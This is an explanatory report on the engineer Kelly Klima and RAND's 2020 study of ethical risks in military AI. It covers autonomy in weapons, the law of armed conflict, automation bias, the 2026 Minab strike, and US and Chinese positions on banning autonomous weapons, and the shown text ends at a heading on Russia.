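# Kelly Klima and RAND's 2020 study of ethical concerns in military AI

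## Kelly Klima's career and the origins of the RAND study

Kelly Klima is a senior engineer at RAND, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and a professor of policy analysis at RAND's graduate school. Most of her research concerns weather, climate and energy, and the choices governments and households face when the future is uncertain. She also co-wrote *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a RAND study for the US Air Force on the ethics of military artificial intelligence (AI). The title page lists her sixth of seven authors, after Forrest Morgan, Benjamin Boudreaux, Andrew Lohn, Mark Ashby and Christian Curriden and before Derek Grossman.

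The study covers the military use of computer systems for tasks that normally need human intelligence, from sorting drone footage to firing missiles. Much of it deals with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person authorising each attack. The front matter does not identify who wrote each chapter, so this report attributes the study's arguments to the whole team.

### Hurricanes and decision analysis

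Klima came to the subject from engineering and atmospheric science. According to Carnegie Mellon University's profile *Kelly Klima*, she earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering at Caltech and two master's degrees at MIT, one in aeronautics and astronautics (2005) and one in earth, atmospheric and planetary science (2008). She completed a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon in 2011. She stayed there as a research scientist and published on heat vulnerability in Pittsburgh, ice storms in a warmer climate and solar power in Gujarat. Rankless' *Kelly Klima*, an online count drawn from a public database, lists 38 papers under her name, of which 11 concern disaster management and seven concern floods.

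Her method is decision analysis. The analyst lists the available actions, assigns probabilities to the events that nobody controls, puts a cost on every combination of action and event, and compares the averages. A good example is the question that Klima, Morgan and colleagues (2011) took up in *Does It Make Sense To Modify Tropical Cyclones?*: if engineers could weaken a hurricane before it reached Miami, should they? (The Morgan here is M. Granger Morgan, her doctoral adviser, not the Forrest Morgan of the RAND study.)

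Klima and her co-authors imagined a storm like Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992, and assumed it was forecast to reach Miami-Dade County in 48 hours. They used the tracks of Atlantic hurricanes from 1953 to 2004 to estimate how much the storm's direction, forward speed and wind speed might still change. Three possibilities for each gave 27 versions of the storm, each with its own probability. They then used a damage model from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency to estimate the dollar losses from each version's winds.

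They considered two kinds of protection against these storms. One was an array of wave-driven pumps, each with a 300-metre tube, that would bring cold water to the surface, depriving the storm of heat. Keeping an array off Miami for the season would cost $0.9–1.5 billion a year and cool the sea by 1 to 1.5°C. Laying one in the path of a single storm would cost $400–700 million and cool the sea by 0.5 to 1°C. The other was to strengthen buildings, mainly with storm shutters, which would cost $1.4–1.8 billion a year for the Florida homes that lacked them.

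The expected cost of an action *a* is C(*a*) + Σ *pᵢ* Dᵢ(*a*), where C is the cost of carrying it out, *pᵢ* is the probability of storm version *i*, and Dᵢ is the damage that version does once the action is in place. The sum covers all 27 versions. In some of them, the storm curves back into the Atlantic. There was a 21 percent chance of this, and doing nothing would then have been cheapest.

On this measure the seasonal pumps came out slightly ahead. But strengthening buildings in every available way cut damage by nearly as much and left a narrower range of possible costs, so a cautious government might prefer it. Unlike shutters, the pumps also need somebody to deploy them, and after a few false alarms officials might hesitate or lose the funding. Klima and colleagues therefore calculated how unreliable the pumps could be before the ranking changed. If the pumps had more than a 30 percent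 chance of failing, shutters on all homes and businesses became the preferred action. The threshold for shutters on homes alone was 60 percent.

These results assume that the pumps work as advertised, which Klima and her co-authors did not test. They acknowledged this and called an operational programme premature. The natural variation between storms was also larger than the effect of either form of protection. Klima's follow-up, *Hurricane Modification and Adaptation in Miami-Dade County, Florida* (2012), extended the comparison to flooding from the sea. A surge barrier worked best against flooding, and a mixture of measures worked best against wind.

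The 2011 paper raised a legal issue that did not fit into its calculation. If people alter a hurricane, it may no longer legally count as an act of God, and they might be liable for the damage. The RAND study discusses a comparable problem with weapons that choose their own targets, but the similarity is not evidence that Klima wrote those pages.

For her doctoral thesis, *Does Tropical Cyclone Modification Make Sense?* (2011), Klima also interviewed and then surveyed Florida residents about modifying hurricanes. They thought it a fairly ineffective way to reduce damage, and they expected it to change a storm's path but not necessarily its strength. In her model, however, the pumps slowed the wind without changing the path. Respondents reported less anger when the path stayed the same and the damage was no worse than scientists had projected. Those who recognised how uncertain hurricane forecasts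 are were angrier at the scientists, so explaining the uncertainty might not win people over.

### Work at RAND

Klima's RAND work on digital technology is a small part of her output. Besides the military study, it consists mainly of *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk* (2018), on which she was the third of seven authors. Published estimates of the global cost of cyber incidents differed enormously, and the team wanted a method that would expose the assumptions behind them.

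Dreyer (2018) built the three-step method into a spreadsheet, *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk Calculator*. The user first identifies the value at risk in each country and industry. The second step estimates the direct cost from the share of each industry's financial exposures that an incident could affect. The last step adds the knock-on cost to other industries, using data from more than 60 countries on what each sector buys from the others.

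Estimates of the direct cost of cybercrime ranged from $275 billion to $6.6 trillion. With knock-on effects included, the total ranged from $799 billion to $22.5 trillion, or 1.1 to 32.4 percent of gross domestic product. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, who advised the project, called it the best attempt he had seen to put a number on the problem, but said the results were "all over the map" (Schneier's *Estimating the Cost of Internet Insecurity*, 2018). A range this wide is more useful as evidence that any single figure for the cost of cybercrime depends heavily on its author's assumptions than as an estimate.

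Klima has since gone back to working on energy and the environment. XPRIZE's profile *Dr. Kelly Klima* describes studies of California's electricity infrastructure, the retirement of natural gas systems, extreme heat and flooding. It mentions AI as a consumer of electricity.

### The Air Force's commission

Kenneth Bray, the Air Force's director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance resources, commissioned the military AI study through Project AIR FORCE, a division of RAND that serves as the Air Force's federally funded research centre. He wanted to know what ethical problems military AI would raise and how it might change the character of war. The request reflected a worry that the United States might be at a disadvantage if it held back on ethical grounds and its rivals did not.

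Morgan and colleagues turned the commission into five research questions:

1. Which significant military uses of AI exist now or will probably emerge in the next 10 to 15 years, and what benefits and dangers do they bring?
2. What legal, moral or ethical issues do they raise, and how much do Americans care about them?
3. What are China and Russia developing, and would either accept international limits?
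4. Do ethical or cultural limits leave any of the three countries with a weakness that an opponent could exploit?
5. What should Air Force leaders do to gain the benefits while reducing the risks?

The last question assumes that the Air Force will use AI. The study includes the arguments about whether armed forces should have such systems at all, but RAND was commissioned to advise on how to proceed.

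The team reviewed the literature, assessed the technology against the law of armed conflict and just-war doctrine, interviewed 29 experts, ran an online survey of about 2,500 people in the United States, and read Chinese and Russian sources. They also consulted classified material to avoid mistakes about foreign programmes, but included none of it. Because the study covered the next 10 to 15 years, they left out the possibility of a machine intelligence that surpasses humans and turns on them.

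The research ran from October 2017 to September 2018. The team presented its work to the Air Force on 27 September 2018 and delivered the report in October, but it was not cleared for public release until March 2020. According to the preface, the report was out of date by then, because new organisations had appeared and governments had acted on many of the topics. The technical chapters have also aged. They describe software that finds and repairs security flaws as unable to match experienced humans, which is no longer true because the software has improved.

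### Autonomy and the loop

Morgan and colleagues distinguish "automated" from "autonomous", which people often use interchangeably. They start from the idea that anyone who delegates a task gives up some control over how it gets done. A machine is automated and has little autonomy if fixed, known rules script the whole task, while a fully autonomous machine would be free to proceed without rules or boundaries. Nearly all real machines fall in between, so autonomy is a matter of degree.

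The team also separates autonomy in motion (machines that act in the physical world) from autonomy at rest (software). Armed drones get the public's attention, but software can be just as deadly. If a program sifts intelligence and marks the wrong building as a target, and its result passes through several layers of staff, the commander who orders the strike may believe that people did the analysis. The software has then in effect chosen the target, even though people ordered the strike and carried it out.

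People usually describe human involvement in a weapon's operation by where the human stands relative to a "loop". The word comes from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side has the advantage. With weapons, the first two steps amount to finding and identifying a target and the last two to attacking it. A human is *in* the loop if the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. A human is *on* the loop if the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If nobody can intervene, the human is *out* of the loop. Engineers call the three arrangements semiautonomous, supervised autonomous and fully autonomous.

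Operators of Aegis, a defence system that US warships have carried since 1983, choose among settings known as doctrines. Under two of them, Semi-Auto and Auto SM, a person must authorise each engagement and is in the loop. A third, Auto-Special, is for attacks with more incoming threats than a crew can handle one by one. The system then engages by itself while the operator, now on the loop, supervises. Operators can switch doctrines, and so move between the two roles, by pushing a button. The ship, radar and missiles stay the same, and an outside observer would struggle to tell which setting was in use.

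An early anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile is an example of a weapon with the human out of the loop. It was designed to circle over the sea, search for ships and attack what it found. The US Navy never used it that way, and withdrew it out of concern that it would hit the wrong vessels.

The boundaries between the three positions are not always clear. If a supervised weapon completes the cycle faster than a person can react, the supervisor has no time to press the stop button, so the weapon is fully autonomous in practice. The classification also depends on how much of an operation the loop covers. An officer who launches a weapon that loiters for hours and makes several strikes might count as being in the loop because of the launch alone. And the scheme hardly applies to software that only advises. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and treat the loop as useful but incomplete.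 That seems right, because the loop describes what a machine permits a person to do but doesn't cover whether the person has the time or information to do it well.

### The law of armed conflict and the CCW

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs the use of weapons in any setting. It comes from treaties, chiefly the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols, and from the customary practice of states. Three of its principles matter most for military AI.

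*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack that would do civilians excessive harm in relation to its military purpose. *Precaution* requires attackers to take steps to spare civilians. All three apply to an attack on an ammunition store beside a block of flats. The commander may target only the store, must judge whether destroying it is worth the likely deaths next door, and may have to strike at another hour or with a smaller bomb if that would endanger fewer people. The proportionality judgement compares military gain with civilian harm, which have no common unit, and it is the hardest of the three to imagine handing to a machine.

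Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol also requires each party to determine, before using a new weapon, whether it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but has long had a policy of carrying out such reviews.

The main diplomatic forum for autonomous weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty in force since 1983. It is intended to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and the specific rules are in protocols that states negotiate under it. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, landmines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

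States party to the CCW first met to discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in 2014. In 2017, after further informal meetings in 2015 and 2016, they moved the talks to a more formal body, a Group of Governmental Experts. Its task was to consider how to define these weapons, what part humans must play in the use of lethal force, and how states might respond. One option was a further protocol prohibiting fully autonomous weapons.

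## The risks of military AI and the arguments about them

### The expert interviews

The study's account of benefits and risks starts from interviews. Morgan and colleagues invited about 30 specialists, chosen for their publications or professional record. Twenty-four accepted in time for a structured interview of up to an hour, and the team later spoke informally with five more. Of the 24, 17 were experts on AI, five on China and four on Russia, including two who were experts on both AI and China. Nine of the 24 had worked in government, seven had served in the armed forces, and 23 were men.

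The interviewers used the "mental models" approach, which uses open questions to let people describe a subject in their own terms. It comes from a 2002 book whose first author was M. Granger Morgan, Klima's doctoral adviser, although the study credits the choice to the team as a whole. Each expert named the benefits of AI that came to mind, then the risks, and two researchers coded the answers separately.

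Faster decisions were the most commonly mentioned benefit, with 13 mentions. The experts also hoped for better use of large volumes of data, more accurate targeting, stronger cyber defence, lower costs, and machines that could operate where enemy defences would kill a crew. The most common risk, with seven mentions, was that decisions would come too fast. When the interviewers asked specifically about ethics, experts worried that machines would make decisions that a person should make (11 responses) and that people would trust the machines too much (nine). Five experts named no ethical risk.

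Morgan and colleagues had doubts about the benefit most often claimed for military AI, faster decisions. Much of the time in a military operation is spent moving people, equipment and munitions, and a quicker decision doesn't shorten that. In a standoff where one side hopes the other will back down, extra time may be an advantage. Buyers who choose weapons for their speed may also end up with fewer safeguards.

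Counts of mentions from 24 hand-picked people reflect what came readily to mind in an hour's conversation, not how likely or serious each risk is. An expert who never mentioned hacking may still have considered it a serious risk. The interviewees also used different definitions of AI and looked anywhere from 0 to 30 years ahead, so two who both named escalation may have been thinking of quite different systems.

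The team used Cronbach's alpha to measure how far the experts' answers moved together. It was 0.75 for the benefits and 0.13 for the risks. The team concluded that experts treated the benefits more or less as one group, while the risks fell into loose clusters: dangerous errors, a greater chance of war, and overconfidence in the machine. With so few people interviewed, this conclusion is tentative at most. The interviews are more useful for identifying risks to examine than for ranking them.

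In the second half of each interview, the expert heard two or three of ten short vignettes. The interviewer asked whether each was plausible, what risks it carried, and what might go wrong if the United States declined to use the technology. One vignette concerned a missile that circles an area looking for air-defence radars, and its versions changed only the human role and the surroundings. At first, a person approves every target, and the target area is a base several miles from any civilians. Then the missile loses contact with its operators and attacks any radar that switches on. In the last version, it does the same close to homes and schools. The team used the answers in its discussion but did not code them, so they produced no statistics.

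### Eleven risks

From the interviews and the literature, Morgan and colleagues drew up a list of 11 risks in three groups.

| Group | Risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical and legal | Law of armed conflict | A weapon attacks civilians or does them excessive harm |
| | Accountability and moral responsibility | Nobody answers for a wrongful attack |
| | Human dignity | A machine that cannot grasp what death means takes a life |
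| | Human rights and privacy | Governments use AI to watch, censor or deceive people |
| Operational | Trust and reliability | Operators trust a system too little to use it well, or too much to notice its mistakes |
| | Hacking, data poisoning and adversarial attacks | An enemy breaks in, corrupts the training data or feeds the system misleading inputs |
| | Accidents and emergent risks | Complex systems interact in ways nobody predicted |
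| Strategic | Thresholds | Leaders use force more readily because fewer of their own troops would die |
| | Escalation management | Fighting intensifies faster than leaders can control it |
| | Proliferation | Cheap, widely available technology reaches terrorists and other hostile groups |
| | Strategic stability | A state fears that AI can find its nuclear launchers, and fires first |

The authors concede that some readers will not regard the operational risks as ethical ones, depending on their moral theory. Someone who judges actions by their results will see a missile that malfunctions and hits a village as a moral matter, while someone who judges by duties may see an engineering failure unless somebody was careless. The categories of risk also overlap. If an enemy tricks an image-recognition program into marking a bus as a tank, the failure is operational, but the deaths that follow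 raise legal questions and might widen the war.

### Law, accountability and dignity

The legal argument against autonomous weapons, which the team takes mainly from the campaign group Human Rights Watch, starts from the duties of distinction and proportionality. A soldier has to read body language and intent to tell a frightened civilian from a fighter without a uniform. Weighing proportionality takes moral judgement as well as calculation. The critics say machines can neither read people in this way nor make moral judgements, and conclude that existing law already prohibits autonomous weapons.

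Defenders reply that almost any weapon can be used unlawfully by the wrong people or in the wrong place, and that this does not make the whole category illegal. An autonomous weapon hunting submarines in the open ocean may never encounter a civilian, so its use would involve no hard judgement. Future systems may also get better at telling civilians from combatants. And under the US defence department's *Law of War Manual*, legal duties fall on persons, not weapons.

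The reply refutes the claim that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, but it leaves the argument about cities largely intact. The manual's position that a person must make the judgement also creates a difficulty for the defenders, because some lawyers infer from it that a weapon may not attack unless a person has judged that particular attack. Morgan and colleagues decline to settle the dispute. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long a commander's judgement remains valid. A judgement that an area of sea contains only warships may hold for hours, but one about a street may be wrong within minutes.

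The argument for an accountability gap works by elimination. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a clinic:

- The weapon itself cannot bear blame or learn from punishment.
- The commander and operator did not choose the clinic, and can say so.
- The developers and testers had no say in where anyone used the weapon.
- The law of armed conflict has no equivalent of a civil suit for negligence.

Critics conclude that nobody is properly responsible, so the threat of punishment deters no one and victims have no one to seek redress from.

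Defenders answer that the military already has a chain of command. Under the *Law of War Manual*, whoever uses an autonomous weapon must refrain if they expect excessive harm to civilians, and they may have a greater duty to take precautions when the weapon is more autonomous. Critics respond that it's unclear who counts as the user. The officer who approved the mission, the operator who launched the weapon and the technician who set its search area could each blame the others.

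The manual closes part of the gap, because a commander who sends an unsuitable weapon into a crowded town has broken a rule. But the rule concerns the harm a person *expects*, so nobody has broken it if the weapon fails in a way that nobody could have foreseen. Ordinary weapons malfunction too, so the critics' case depends on unforeseeable failures being much more common with AI. Later, in 2020, the defence department adopted principles under which people must exercise judgement and accountability throughout an AI system's development and use, according to Anneken, Burkart and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, a white paper by researchers at the defence manufacturer Hensoldt and the Fraunhofer research institute. These principles do not remove the problem, because they make many people each responsible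 for some part, which is close to what the critics complained of.

The dignity argument applies even to a weapon that never makes mistakes. Its premises are that every human life has inherent worth, that killing can respect this worth only if the killer can understand what it means to take a life, and that a machine cannot. The conclusion is that a machine should not decide to kill even a lawful target. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, objected to "death by algorithm", arguing that it treats people as interchangeable. General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking US military officer, told the Senate in 2017 that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life.

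Morgan and colleagues answer only a related claim, that soldiers need emotions such as compassion in order to hold back. They note that fear and anger also lead soldiers to harm civilians. They say the question of dignity itself is too complex to resolve, so they leave the argument's central premise unchallenged. One objection is that a gunner who fires at map coordinates never considers the people there as individuals, yet few people think artillery violates dignity in a way that rifles do not. A defender of the argument could reply that the gunner at least decided to fire. But somebody also decides to launch an autonomous weapon, so the disagreement is then about how closely a human decision must be tied to each death. Diplomats argue about the same question when they debate standards of human control.

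### Automation bias and the Patriot shootdowns

All three arguments concern machines that act without a person's approval. Keeping a person involved does not remove the danger, however, because people tend to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it, which is called automation bias.

The study's main example is the Patriot, a US air-defence missile system that can engage targets by itself while its crew supervises. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. In another incident that year, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy aircraft mistaken for an Iraqi missile, killing the pilot. An Army Research Laboratory review of friendly-fire incidents in that war found that a major factor was operators "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

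The crews were on the loop and could have intervened, but they would first have had to conclude that the system was wrong while it was warning them of an attack. Telling operators to be more sceptical is only a partial remedy, since a crew that hesitates over a real missile may die. Complex software makes the problem worse when operators cannot see how it reached its answer, because they then have little basis for deciding when to doubt it.

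### The "flash war"

Two systems can also work as designed and still cause a disaster together. Morgan and colleagues compare this danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another at high speed and US share prices fell sharply within minutes. A person studying any one of the programs would not have predicted the crash, because it resulted from how they interacted.

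In a "flash war", one side's autonomous armed drones might treat a manoeuvre by the other side's drones as an attack and fire, and the other side's would fire back. Each exchange would trigger the next before either government had understood the first, leaving no time for diplomacy.

The study describes a small accident of a similar kind from the 1991 Gulf War. The crew of the battleship USS *Missouri* believed an Iraqi missile was approaching and released a cloud of chaff to confuse it. A Phalanx gun on the nearby USS *Jarrett*, which was in an automatic mode, detected the chaff and fired at it. Four rounds hit the *Missouri*, but nobody was hurt.

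The comparison with the stock market shows how rapid escalation could begin, but gives little evidence of how likely it is. Armed forces do not usually connect their weapons to an enemy's as tightly as traders connect to an exchange. But an exchange can suspend trading and cancel sales, while two countries at war have no higher authority that can order them to stop.

### Software that recommends targets

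The study also warns that with "autonomy at rest", software may in effect choose a target without the commander's knowledge. This warning is less dramatic but has proved more immediately relevant. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, divide such software by what it does. Some programs process intelligence, for instance by finding vehicles in satellite images. Others, such as Israel's Lavender, nominate targets. Israeli intelligence analysts told reporters that Lavender gives individuals a risk score based on data such as their phone records, social media connections and how often they move house, and flags the highest scorers for possible attack. Both types can make the same mistakes, but a program that nominates targets lets people hand over more of the decision to kill. Wood and colleagues also argue that criticism of one type of system often fails to apply to another,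 which is a fair complaint about a category as broad as autonomy at rest.

Project Maven has moved from the first type towards the second. When the RAND team studied it, Maven was a year-old Pentagon effort to pick out objects in drone video. By 2026 its successor, the Maven Smart System, was combining data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the system supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in that year's war with Iran.

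One of those strikes, on an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, tests the RAND argument. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. The Wall Street Journal reported that no one had acted on an analyst's earlier warning about the data, according to InoSMI's Russian translation, *Обо всем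 знали* (2026).

The deaths are far better documented than the software's part in them. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, and the press accounts depend heavily on officials describing it. If those accounts are accurate, the strike followed the route that Morgan and colleagues had described, from a program's recommendation to a human attack. The one difference was that Maven was so widely used that commanders can hardly have thought people alone were doing the analysis. That knowledge evidently did not lead anyone to catch the error.

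It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without AI. Old records and images can mislead human analysts too. Software may have mattered mainly by letting the military process targets faster than its staff could check them. Critics raised this danger at a Washington hearing that Oliverio (2026) covered in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision at Minab. Even if he is right, the software could still have contributed to the strike, because automation bias affects the people who make final decisions.

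US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Expanding the use of AI makes sense if the main fault was old data, which a program could compare with newer images, but if the main fault was overreliance on AI, it gives people one more output to accept without checking.

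Minab is a single case, so it can't show how often Maven helped people avoid errors. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early use of military AI in Somalia. Civilian harm increased after the technology was introduced, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. AI may not have caused the increase, since the number and location of strikes also affect the toll. But the finding counts against the assumption, common among RAND's interviewees, that AI would make attacks more precise.

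### Two technical judgements from 2018

Morgan and colleagues judged that machines were worse than experienced people at finding software flaws. They had in mind the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which programs attacked and defended computer systems without human help. Their judgment was reasonable for the technology of the time. Some of their interviewees correctly expected such programs to improve, and by late 2026, AI can find serious flaws that experienced programmers have missed.

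That makes one of the vignettes much less hypothetical. It concerned an AI that finds weaknesses in commercial software used by both an enemy's drones and American civilians. A military that keeps such a flaw secret can use it to attack the drones, but it leaves its own population exposed to anyone else who finds it, which becomes more likely as the tools improve.

The study excluded existential risk over a period that ends between 2028 and 2033, and no machine intent on eliminating humanity has appeared so far. The exclusion was a sensible way to limit a study for the Air Force, but as a forecast it relied on the state of AI in 2018, when the authors could describe human-level performance with language as elusive and the use of game-playing AI for military strategy as "very aspirational". AI has since advanced much faster and more generally than those remarks suggest, and a study begun now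 would need to argue for the exclusion at some length.

The authors left out the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence. Picturing it as a hostile robot from the *Terminator* films also made it easy to set aside, but people can lose control of a powerful system that isn't hostile. The study does cover routes to catastrophe that don't require superintelligence. It includes a version of the concern about control under accidents, where it cites a warning by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, that pursuing military superiority tends to increase the risk of losing control. It also considers whether AI could provoke a nuclear war by making a country's launchers easier to find.

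## American, Chinese and Russian positions on limiting autonomous weapons

In 2018, the United States and Russia opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons, while China called for a ban. In practice, their positions were closer. All three were developing military AI and said that people should keep some control over weapons. None had proposed a rule that would have stopped a weapon it was known to be building.

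### The United States and Directive 3000.09

The United States held that armed forces should develop autonomy cautiously and that the law of armed conflict already set the necessary limits. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the military would use autonomy "only to empower humans", and not to let machines decide on lethal force by themselves. At the CCW in August 2018, the US delegation also argued that autonomy can help a weapon carry out its commander's intent more precisely, and that banning all such weapons could therefore leave civilians worse off.

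The US military also had its own reasons for caution. In a 1996 exercise, a Phalanx gun was supposed to shoot down a target towed by a US Navy aircraft. It locked onto the aircraft instead and destroyed it, though the crew ejected and survived. Morgan and colleagues add that autonomy is less useful in attack than in defence. Attackers choose the time and place, so they gain less from speed, and they can call off a strike that would endanger civilians.

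Some of this restraint had little to do with ethics. The U.S. Navy cancelled the X-47B, an experimental combat drone that had landed autonomously on an aircraft carrier, because of its cost and lack of stealth. A government that cancels a weapon for such reasons may well return to it when the technology improves.

The main written limit is Directive 3000.09, which the US defence department issued in 2012. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". If an autonomous weapon can't finish its attacks within the time its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions. The directive doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, but Morgan and colleagues considered it the most advanced policy any government had published.

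The department reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase about human judgment. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions because the push to put AI into weapons had exposed disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

The Pentagon is now organising for autonomous warfare on a much larger scale. Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for the command in September 2026. It would be the military's 12th combatant command. Combatant commands run American operations in a region or field. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the work by early December. A new command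 doesn't change the legal standard, but it is hard to reconcile with the reluctance the RAND team described.

### Human control and human judgment

Many advocates of regulation prefer a different standard, meaningful human control. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued in a 2016 briefing for CCW delegates that this control should cover a weapon's design, its use, and accountability afterwards. The US delegation described a similar scope for human judgment. The two sides therefore broadly agree about when people should be involved, and differ more over what those people must be able to do.

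In the RAND vignettes, a radar-hunting missile loses contact with its operators. If its commander had sent it to circle over a desert for two hours, losing contact would end the commander's "control", since that word suggests a continuing ability to redirect or stop the missile. The commander may still have exercised "judgment", which suggests a sound decision, if the missile had performed reliably in tests before launch and nobody lived nearby. The US delegation said the aim of human judgment was to "help effectuate the intent of commanders", and a missile can carry out that intent after its commander has lost contact with it.

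But the phrases alone don't determine the answer in this case. An advocate of meaningful control could accept the limits on area and time as a form of control, and a supporter of the American standard could decide that two hours was too long to be appropriate.

American diplomats described meaningful human control as "subjective and thus difficult to understand". Morgan and colleagues fairly replied that the American term, "appropriate", also needs a definition. China's delegation complained about both terms. The American wording has one practical advantage in that it openly allows the human role to vary. A warship facing a salvo of missiles needs a different arrangement from an aircraft over a city. But outsiders have little basis for saying that anyone has broken a standard that varies with circumstances.

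Either phrase would be more precise if states attached specific limits to it. The RAND team lists several possible limits, including how long a weapon may operate without new instructions, how far it may travel, what it may attack and how quickly an operator must be able to intervene. Negotiators have since tried to combine the two standards. In its account of talks in early 2026, the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will placed meaningful human control alongside "CAHJC", short for context-appropriate human judgement and control. The compromise term includes both judgement and control but doesn't specify how much of either a commander needs.

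### China's proposed ban

China's delegation called for a binding protocol in December 2016, citing the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model. In 2018 it asked states to "ban the use of fully autonomous weapon systems". It doubted that such weapons could distinguish soldiers from civilians, and feared that they would make war cheaper and therefore more frequent. It also argued that states' legal reviews of new weapons differed too much for states to rely on one another's. It said a ban would first need a precise definition of the weapons it covered.

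These are serious arguments, and the demand for a definition was a reasonable response to the American and European vocabulary. But Morgan and colleagues also report a Chinese suggestion that each state decide for itself what meaningful human control requires, which would bring back the vagueness China had complained about.

China proposed a definition that required an autonomous weapon to have all of five features. The table applies this definition to two systems that many people would call autonomous: Aegis in its automatic mode, and a loitering munition (a missile that circles while it searches for a target) that nobody can call back.

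| Feature | Aegis in automatic mode | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality: it carries enough payload to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the entire task | No, an operator supervises | Yes, after launch |
| Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it starts | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect: it kills regardless of conditions and targets | No, it engages incoming threats | No, if it attacks only radars, for example |
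| Evolution: it learns and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No | No, unless it learns during the mission |

Aegis falls outside the ban because an operator can stop it. The munition comes closer, but Morgan and colleagues conclude that it would count only if it also learned and changed its behaviour unpredictably. The fourth feature narrows the ban at least as much. A weapon that kills regardless of its target violates the principle of distinction, so the proposal would have banned only weapons that were already illegal and that few commanders would want, because they could neither stop nor predict them.

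China was developing drone swarms, stealthy attack drones and software to recognise targets. The RAND team found no Chinese weapon known to be fully autonomous, but judged that several could probably work without human approval after a software change. China's proposal would not have restricted any of this work.

### China's sincerity and its treaty record

The narrow definition is the best evidence that China wanted credit for supporting a ban without giving anything up. Morgan and colleagues found a precedent in China's approach to the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states may intervene to stop mass atrocities. After 2009 China moved from openly opposing the principle to supporting it while trying to limit its scope.

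China's leaders had a selfish reason to worry about autonomous weapons. The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party, which watches its soldiers closely and dislikes delegating authority. In 2017 the authorities quickly shut down two chatbots that had made disloyal statements about the party. The party probably doesn't want missiles that behave unexpectedly either. But its desire for control could also favour autonomy, because it might come to trust a machine under central command more than a junior officer.

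Would China have kept to a treaty? Its record on other weapons is mixed:

- **Landmines and cluster munitions.** China never joined the treaties banning them and produces both openly.
- **Biological weapons.** China joined the ban in 1984. The US State Department claimed in 2002 and 2006 that it appeared to have an active programme, but by 2010 was raising only lesser concerns, such as China's failure to acknowledge its past work.
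- **Chemical weapons.** China joined the ban in 1997 and does not seem to have an active programme, although the United States penalised Chinese companies in the early 2000s for selling equipment with possible weapons uses to Iran.
- **Blinding lasers.** After signing the CCW protocol, China stopped making the ZM-87, which could blind people permanently. It later developed lasers that reportedly blind only temporarily, and US officials accused it of aiming lasers at American aircraft.

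Morgan and colleagues conclude that China shows more restraint where it has signed a treaty than where it has not. These examples fit that pattern, but they don't establish that the treaties caused the restraint. Governments tend to sign bans on weapons they can do without, and China may have stayed out of the landmine treaty because it wanted landmines. The ZM-87 is better evidence, since China gave up a weapon it was already making. The team also found that China had few legal procedures for checking new weapons, so it might break a commitment its leaders meant to keep.

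In a 2022 working paper for the CCW talks, China used the five features from its 2018 proposal to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which would be banned. States would regulate the remaining, "acceptable" ones. This improved on the 2018 proposal by addressing weapons outside the ban, but the ban itself remained about as narrow. When the UN General Assembly held its first vote on autonomous weapons in December 2023, the United States voted for the resolution, China abstained and Russia voted against.

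### Russia's case against new rules

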